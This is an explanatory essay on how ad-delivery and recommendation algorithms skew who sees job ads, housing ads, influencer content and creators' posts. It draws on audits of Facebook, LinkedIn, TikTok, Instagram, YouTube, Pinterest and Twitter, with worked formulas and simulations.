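Facebook could defend showing lumberjack job ads mostly to men by arguing that more men than women have experience in the work, since American law lets job ads favour people with the necessary qualifications. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested this defence with pairs of real jobs that require similar skills but have different proportions of women. One pair was delivery driving for Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and for Instacart, where more than half were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller.

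The researchers ran both ads in each pair at the same time, to the same audience of roughly equal numbers of men and women, and repeated each test on three audiences. On Facebook, the ad for the employer or industry with more women reached a significantly higher share of women in all nine runs. On LinkedIn, only one of nine runs showed a significant difference, and it was barely significant. Nine tests, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive.

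LinkedIn's ad delivery was probably less skewed than Facebook's, but it could still have been somewhat skewed. LinkedIn does not report viewers' sex, so the researchers inferred it from their county, which was missing for about a third or more of the views. In one run, women accounted for 49% of the identifiable views of the Domino's ad and 54% for the Instacart ad, but the sample was too small to distinguish that gap from chance.

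The researchers had asked the platforms to show these ads to people likely to apply. When they instead asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but remained significant in at least two of three runs for every pair. The employer's choice of goal therefore explains only part of the skew.

The pairs rule out differences in qualifications as an explanation, but not differences in interest. Women may be more likely than men to click on an Instacart ad, in which case Facebook's predictions could be accurate. Imana and colleagues argue that this may not legally justify showing a job to fewer women.

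### What Meta changed after the 2022 settlement

The U.S. Department of Justice sued Meta over housing ads, and they settled in June 2022. Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to offer no targeting options that directly describe or relate to protected traits. It also paid a $115,054 penalty, the maximum under the housing law at the time, and built a Variance Reduction System to correct how ads were delivered.

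The system compares each group's share of an ad's views with its share of all ad views among eligible users:

$$\text{variance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g |\text{eligible share}_g - \text{actual share}_g|$$

If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience but women get 60% of the views, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. The system then raises or lowers bids to bring each group's share of views closer to its share of the eligible audience. For housing ads with at least 1,000 views, Meta must keep the variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of ads by sex and 81% by race. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes. The part of the system that adjusts bids doesn't receive any individual's sex or race, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that, if the adjustment works, it has the same effect as using them directly.

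In the first independent test, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of ads for things such as golf, a hair product and university courses. They labelled one ad in each pair as housing, which switched the system on. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. Most ads had little variance by sex even without the system.

The researchers couldn't see the true eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the corrected ads. This may make the corrected ads look closer to the target than they were. The change in the hair-product ad's audience, from 60–65% Black without the system to 43–44% with it, doesn't depend on that estimate.

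On average, correction reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, fewer people in both groups saw it, so the system made the audience more equal partly by reducing the ad's reach.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but it seems to have much less effect there. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was still 55–60% Black. They tested only that ad, on three audiences, so results might differ for other ads.

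Meta could also comply with the settlement without benefiting users much. The settlement counts views instead of people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal delivery to men and women. It also lets Meta choose which ads to leave uncorrected. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of the views. The targets would allow Meta to exempt large campaigns, though Imana and colleagues have no evidence that it does.

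Advertisers can try to correct the skew themselves by buying separate ads for men and women. Corpus and Koenecke helped a state agency do this for Google Search ads about support for small businesses (*Into the Unknown*, 2026). When the agency asked Google to maximise clicks, men accounted for 55% of views by people whose sex Google had inferred. When it asked for visitors who then used the website's resources, men accounted for 48.6%. The same ad can therefore reach more men or more women depending on the goal, though these skews are far smaller than those for Facebook's job ads.

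Splitting the click campaign's budget equally between men and women reduced the male share to 52%. The share stayed above 50% because women cost more to reach. The split also excluded everyone whose sex Google didn't know. Including those people made the ads cheaper but left the male share at 54.7%, close to its original level.

### Commercial videos shown to minors on TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act bans platforms from using profiling to choose ads for users they know to be minors. But the Act treats content as an ad only if the platform itself is paid to promote it. If a cosmetics company pays an influencer for a make-up video and pays TikTok nothing, the video is not an ad under the Act.

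To see what this exemption allows, *The DSA's Blind Spot* used pairs of test accounts that appeared to be in Germany. In each pair, one user was 16 or 17 according to the account's birth date, and the other was 20 or 21. Both had the same sex and interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). The researchers dropped a fourth pair, on politics, because its videos were hard to classify. After a day of training, each account spent an hour a day on TikTok for ten days in December 2025. It watched, liked and bookmarked videos about its interest and skipped the rest.

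A vision-language model sorted the 7,095 videos into formal ads sold through TikTok, commercial videos that creators had disclosed with TikTok's labels, commercial videos without a label, and everything else. The three minors' accounts saw 28 formal ads, 14 labeled commercial videos and 223 unlabeled ones.

The researchers measured profiling by comparing accounts of the same age. Of the disclosed and undisclosed ads shown to the minor interested in beauty, 91.9% were about beauty, compared with 5.6% for the other two minors. The profiling effect is the difference, about 86 percentage points.

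| Interest | Formal ads, adults | Disclosed and undisclosed ads, adults | Disclosed and undisclosed ads, minors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beauty | 16.4 | 60.5 | 86.3 |
| Fitness | 10.4 | 67.2 | 83.7 |
| Gaming | 14.4 | 87.3 | 93.2 |

Profiling was 5 to 8 times as strong in creators' ads to minors as in formal ads to adults. These cases differ in both the user's age and the kind of ad. Among adults alone, profiling was about 4 to 6 times as strong in creators' ads as in formal ones, so the kind of ad explains most of the gap. TikTok's recommender probably treats an influencer's ad like any other video, so an account that likes every beauty video will also get beauty ads. A teenager with several interests would probably get ads that match those interests less closely.

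*The DSA's Blind Spot* reports that the minors' interests matched 13 of the 14 disclosed ads and 204 of the 223 undisclosed ones. These rates are nearly equal, so they don't support the paper's description of profiling as strongest in undisclosed ads. However, the minors saw far more undisclosed ads than disclosed ones, and a missing label makes it harder for them to recognise an ad.

The researchers conclude that TikTok complies with the ban for formal ads. The data are too limited to confirm this, because one minor's account received no formal ads and another received only seven, three of which matched its interest.

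### Why skew is easier to demonstrate in advertising

An advertiser on Facebook chooses the ad, its eligible audience and its budget. An auditor can therefore run two ads at once with the same audience and budget, so that both face the same rival advertisers and the same mix of people online. If one ad then reaches far more men, the difference must come from how the platform handles the ads' content. Each ad serves as the baseline for the other. Researchers who study ordinary feeds can rarely choose which posts compete for a user's attention, and they have to argue about the right baseline.

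Platforms also tell advertisers who saw their ads, but *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) notes that outside auditors get only aggregated reports. The TikTok audit had none of these advantages. Its researchers controlled the accounts but not the ads, so it shares the weaknesses of other test-account studies.

The Facebook audits show that a platform can keep an item from a group without being asked to. But the audits measure differences between groups, so they can't show whether any one person's feed is narrow.

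The audit results don't transfer directly to news. News posts in a feed don't normally carry bids, so the skew that comes from competition between advertisers has no direct equivalent there. Predictions of how people will respond affect both ads and news, but a news feed also draws on whom people follow and what they have read before. None of the audits measured the news people saw or their opinions, or checked whether people who missed a job ad heard about the job some other way.

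## Whether sorting audiences favours some creators over others

Creators who post for free depend on the platform to find them viewers, because they can't raise a bid to reach more people as advertisers can.

### How a new post finds viewers

Instagram used to rank recommended reels, its short videos, mainly by how each account's followers responded to them. As a result, the accounts with the largest followings often got the most reach, according to Instagram's *Helping Creators Find New Audiences*.

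The newer system works in rounds. Instagram's *Helping creators of all sizes break through* (2025) explains that a new reel goes to followers and to a small group of other people the company expects to enjoy it. The reels that do best go to a slightly larger group, the best of those go to a still larger one, and so on. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, compares the first round to an "audition", according to Pitchonnet's *How Instagram ranks posts*. Tech Brew (2020) described a similar process at TikTok.

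When a platform tests a video, some of the first viewers get one they don't want. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google limits this problem on a platform with billions of users. Google reserves one place in the recommendations for items that are new or have had few positive responses. A two-tower model picks 50 of these for the user, based on what the items contain. Further ranking steps, which occasionally give an extra chance to items whose appeal is uncertain, reduce the 50 to one. Once enough people have watched an item, it leaves the reserved place and has to compete for the others.

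In a month-long experiment, the reserved place increased the time people spent on small creators' work by 5.5% and reduced total time on the platform by 0.12%. Creators also uploaded more. The ordinary recommender had apparently been failing to recommend work that people were willing to watch.

Established posts on Pinterest owed part of their lead to prediction errors. In *PinEqualizer*, Pinterest engineers Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain that ranking models can rely too heavily on a post's past engagement, which a new post doesn't have. Such models predict too little engagement for new posts and too much for old ones. The engineers randomly hid the engagement figures during training, so the model had to rely more on the content. This and other changes since 2024 contributed to a 350% increase in how often Pinterest showed new posts.

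Pinterest can't test every new post either, so it chooses those with the highest estimated response rate:

$$\hat r = \frac{\alpha N + e}{N + n}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a starting estimate and $N$ is its weight. Pinterest has shown the post $n$ times and recorded $e$ positive responses. Pinterest originally took $\alpha$ from people's overall engagement with the provider's content. It now uses a model that considers the post's content and outside information about the post and its provider.

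Suppose two posts each get 4 positive responses in 50 showings. If $N$ is 100 and their starting estimates are 10% and 2%, their new estimates are 9.3% and 4%. After 1,000 showings with the same 8% response rate, the estimates would be 8.2% and 7.5%, so the starting estimates would hardly matter. But the post that started at 2% may never get 1,000 showings, because its early estimate is too low.

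### A niche creator's first audience

In an invented example, one creator's videos please 10% of all users. Another creator restores old sewing machines. These videos please 30% of a niche that makes up 5% of users, and 6% of everyone else. Overall, they please:

$$0.05\times 0.30 + 0.95\times 0.06 = 7.2\%$$

The platform releases a video more widely if at least 8% of its first audience like it. If that audience is large and random, the first creator's video passes this threshold and the sewing-machine restorer's fails.

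With a small test audience, luck can reverse these results. If the platform tests each video on 200 random users, the restorer has about a 37% chance of passing, and the other creator has about a 14% chance of failing. With 2,000 users, these chances fall to about 9% and 0.1%.

If the first audience comes from the niche, the restorer's video passes the first round easily. How far it spreads after that depends on how the platform scores later rounds. If the platform judges each round separately, the video stops spreading when it leaves the niche, because only 6% of other users like it. It then reaches 5% of users, even though 79% of the people who would like it are outside the niche.

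If the platform instead uses the average response so far, the video spreads much further, because the niche's enthusiasm keeps the average from falling below 8% until the video has reached 60% of users. That is better for the restorer, but 92% of those users get a video they don't like. To avoid this trade-off, the platform would have to predict which people outside the niche are among the 6%.

### Whether YouTube labels channels

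Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, says in Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025* that the system is "pulling" videos for each viewer who opens the site, not "pushing out" videos as creators imagine. Some creators believe instead that a platform gives each channel a fixed label, such as "gaming", and shows its videos only to people who fit. YouTube's help page says the system uses fresh performance data for each video, so one failed experiment won't necessarily hurt a channel, but it warns that frequently posting videos that don't appeal to viewers can affect the channel's performance over time.

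A channel could get stuck with one audience even without a fixed label. Suppose a gaming channel posts a cooking video. YouTube's recommendations are based partly on people's subscriptions and watch history, so many of the video's first viewers will probably be gamers. If they ignore it, its early viewing data will be poor. People who like cooking may then never see it, and to the creator this would look the same as if the channel had a fixed label.

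No one seems to have independently tested either account. Instagram lets creators partly avoid the problem by posting trial reels, which at first go only to people who don't follow the creator.

### Measuring unequal reach

The Gini coefficient is a common measure of how unequally a platform distributes reach. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility*, calculate it by putting $n$ creators in order from the least seen to the most seen:

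$$G = \frac{2\,(r_1 + 2r_2 + \dots + n\,r_n)}{n\,(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n)} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

Here $r_i$ is the number of times that the creator in position $i$ appears in users' feeds. If four creators appear 5, 10, 15 and 70 times, then:

$$G = \frac{2\,(5 + 2\times 10 + 3\times 15 + 4\times 70)}{4\times 100} - \frac{5}{4} = 1.75 - 1.25 = 0.5$$

The result is 0 if every creator gets the same reach. If one creator gets all the reach, it is 0.75 with four creators and close to 1 with thousands.

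A high Gini coefficient doesn't prove that a platform is unfair. In the simulations in *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (2026), feeds that put the highest-quality posts first were among the most unequal. The coefficient also doesn't show which creators appear most, so it would stay the same if the creators with 5 and 70 appearances swapped places.

Morini and colleagues compared seven kinds of feed in a simulation of 1,000 users over 60 days. Ranking by popularity concentrated reach on a few posts, because early reactions brought more exposure and therefore more reactions. Drawing 60% of the popularity-ranked feed from followed accounts shifted reach towards creators who already had many followers. Collaborative filtering, which recommends what users with similar histories liked, spread reach widely.

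The simulated users chose posts at random from the ten in their feed, so no post was better than any other. The concentration under popularity ranking therefore came from early luck, which is useful evidence that a feed can create stars without any difference in quality. But users who choose at random have no tastes for collaborative filtering to learn, so the simulation is weaker evidence that collaborative filtering would spread reach across creators on a real platform.

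### Who gained reach on Twitter

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* measured concentration on Twitter in February 2023 using centralisation, which compares the most widely seen account with all the others. Centralisation was 0.24 in the chronological feed and 0.46 in the algorithmic one.

Nearly all of this difference came from Elon Musk's account. Most accounts in the data reached only one or two people, so centralisation was close to the share of the 376 participants who saw the top account. For Musk, that share rose from 25% to 48%. The algorithm barely changed how many people saw the accounts in second to tenth place, which reached between 32 and 74 people in the chronological feed and between 34 and 68 in the algorithmic feed.

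Only Musk and the US president's official account were in the top ten of both the chronological and algorithmic feeds. Most of the others in the chronological feed were news organisations, while those in the algorithmic feed were mainly commentators and entertainment accounts. After the researchers adjusted for differences between accounts, verified businesses and government accounts still lost reach. Paying for Twitter Blue made no difference, nor did having more followers. A reply or repost from Musk was associated with about four extra viewers per 1,000 users.

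Smaller accounts may have lost exposure too. Participants saw 22,900 different accounts in their chronological feeds but only 11,800 in their algorithmic ones. But the algorithmic feeds also contained fewer posts, so ranking can't account for the whole drop.

### Women and niche artists in music recommendations

Recommenders often have a popularity bias, meaning they recommend popular items too much. If past discrimination has made women artists less popular on average, this bias could continue that discrimination. Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021), in *Break the Loop*, interviewed nine musicians, who all thought it important to promote women's music. The researchers then trained a recommender on listening records from Last.fm and compared its top ten artists for each listener with those from two simpler methods. The table counts first place as 0.

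| Method | Average place of first woman | Average place of first man | Share of women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personalised | 6.8 | 0.6 | 25.4% |
| Most popular artists | 0.1 | 1.7 | 32.4% |
| Random | 3.3 | 0.3 | 23.3% |

Women made up 25.3% of the artists in people's past listening and almost the same share of their personalised recommendations. But listeners typically had to go past six or seven men to reach the first woman recommended, and people interact most with the top of a list.

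The first woman and the first man both appeared lower in the recommender's lists than in the random lists. Pushing women down within each list would have moved the first man closer to the top, so this pattern suggests that some listeners got nearly all men and others nearly all women. If so, the recommender was sorting listeners by the gender of the artists they already played, which makes it hard for a new female artist to reach people who play only men.

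Ferraro and colleagues simulated a remedy that moved every male artist down the recommendation list by a fixed number of places. Over 20 rounds, exposure became more equal between women and men. But the simulated listeners played everything in their top ten, so their habits were bound to change. Real listeners might skip the new recommendations.

The same data contain the best evidence for personalisation. The personalised lists included 15,194 different artists, while the lists of popular artists included only 336. The popularity method recommended a larger share of women, but it would have left out nearly all the women artists in the data. Spotify's podcast experiment offers similar evidence, since personalisation made people's listening differ more from one another's. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) reports that exploration helps both future hits and niche items find an audience,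 and that a larger pool of such items is associated with more satisfied users.

Counting how many artists are recommended can make reach look more equal than it is, because an artist who appears in one person's list counts as much as one who appears in many. More than half of the 33,325 artists in the Last.fm data didn't appear in anyone's personalised top ten.

### Creators' earnings

Many creators depend on reach for their income. Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2025), in *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, analysed the earnings of more than 100,000 creators on Patreon, where fans pay for extra content. Patreon does little to help people discover creators, so most creators find their fans on other platforms.

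The researchers fitted a power law, in which the density of creators who earn an amount $x$ is proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$. A lower $\alpha$ means more unequal earnings. Among creators who used only Instagram, $\alpha$ fell from about 2.1 in 2021 to 1.84 in 2024. Under the 2021 fit, creators who earned at least a given amount were about 13 times as common as those who earned at least ten times that amount. Under the 2024 fit, they were only 7 times as common. Inequality also rose among creators on YouTube, Twitch and Facebook.

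This could result from more algorithmic recommendation, but Strauss and colleagues say they can't separate that from other causes. A creator's earnings depend on attention, on how many viewers become paying fans, and on how much each pays. The types of creators who use Patreon may also have changed. The biggest earners were the least likely to disclose their income, so the researchers had to estimate many of the figures that matter most.

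### When creators specialise

Creators change what they make to suit the system. Instagram advises them to start with a hook in the first three seconds and to make reels that strangers can understand. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt write in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (2022) that musicians have altered the length and structure of songs in response to Spotify.

Jagadeesan and colleagues used game theory to work out when competing producers make similar items and when they specialise. In their model, each user and each item has an embedding. The platform multiplies the two to get the item's value to the user, as in matrix factorisation, then shows each user the item with the highest value. Each producer makes one item, $p$, and earns:

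$$\text{profit} = \text{users won} - \|p\|^{\beta}$$

The length of the item's embedding, $\|p\|$, represents quality, and its direction represents genre. A higher $\beta$ makes costs rise faster as quality increases.

For example, one user might care only about comedy, (1, 0), and another only about drama, (0, 1). A pure comedy at (1, 0) is worth 1 to the first user and costs 1 to make. A film at (1, 1) is worth 1 to both users. Its length is √2, so it costs $2^{\beta/2}$. If $\beta$ is 1, this film costs 1.41, which is less than the 2 it would cost to make a comedy and a drama separately. If $\beta$ is 4, it costs 4, so two separate films are cheaper.

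The costs are equal when $\beta$ is 2, and Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that this is also the threshold for specialisation. Up to 2, there is an equilibrium in which all producers choose the same genre. Above 2, they always spread across several. If the users fall into two equal groups whose tastes have a cosine similarity of $s$, the threshold is:

$$\beta^* = \frac{2}{1-s}$$

The threshold rises to 4 at a similarity of 0.5 and to 20 at 0.9. Producers therefore specialise when users' tastes differ enough and pleasing everyone is expensive enough, regardless of how many producers there are. Specialists can make a profit because they face less competition within their genre, whereas producers who all make the same genre compete their profits away.

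This suggests that coarse cohorts could reduce the variety of what creators make. If a platform put the comedy fan and the drama fan in one cohort and gave both the average taste, (0.5, 0.5), all creators would aim at that average. Finer sorting would give them a reason to make comedies and dramas. But the model assumes that the platform knows everyone's tastes exactly, so it leaves out the effects of first audiences and early luck.

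### How ranking changes what people post

Clementson is less optimistic about how creators adapt. He calls engagement ranking a "selection environment" because people learn from it what to post. But selection can change the supply of posts even if nobody learns anything. Suppose 20 of 100 accounts post angry messages and get plenty of reach, while the other 80 are calm and get little. If 10% of the remaining calm accounts quit each month and none of the angry ones do, angry accounts will make up 47% of those left after a year.

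Clementson's article is a commentary, but the Google experiment supports part of the argument, since creators uploaded more when new items got more exposure. In the Twitter data, accounts with more agitating posts gained reach, but the data cover only about two weeks, so they can't show whether greater reach made anyone's posts more agitating. To find out, researchers would have to change the reach of randomly chosen creators and follow what they post.

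### Separating sorting from quality and luck

A creator may reach few people because the platform chose the wrong audience, because the work is poor, or because the first viewers happened not to like it. View counts can't distinguish these explanations, but a platform could do so with three tests:

- To measure luck, it could send the same post to several separate first audiences and see how much its final reach varies.
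- To measure general appeal, it could show each post to a random sample of users and record how many like it.
- To measure the effect of sorting, it could randomly give some posts a random first audience and others an audience chosen in the usual way, then compare their final reach.

An ordinary experiment that divides only the users would give misleading results, because a post that finds an audience in one group can become popular and spread to the other. Wang and colleagues at Google therefore divided the content as well, so that people in each group could see only that group's items. They often kept all of a creator's work in the same group. Gudmundsson and colleagues decided against this design at Pinterest, partly because giving users less content to choose from makes the service worse during the test.

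Outside researchers would need records of who saw each post in each round, how they responded, and which posts the platform could have shown but didn't. Morini and colleagues point out that the posts not shown are usually missing from the data available to outsiders. In the EU, researchers could request these records under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, though a study of musicians' reach might not count as research on systemic risks.
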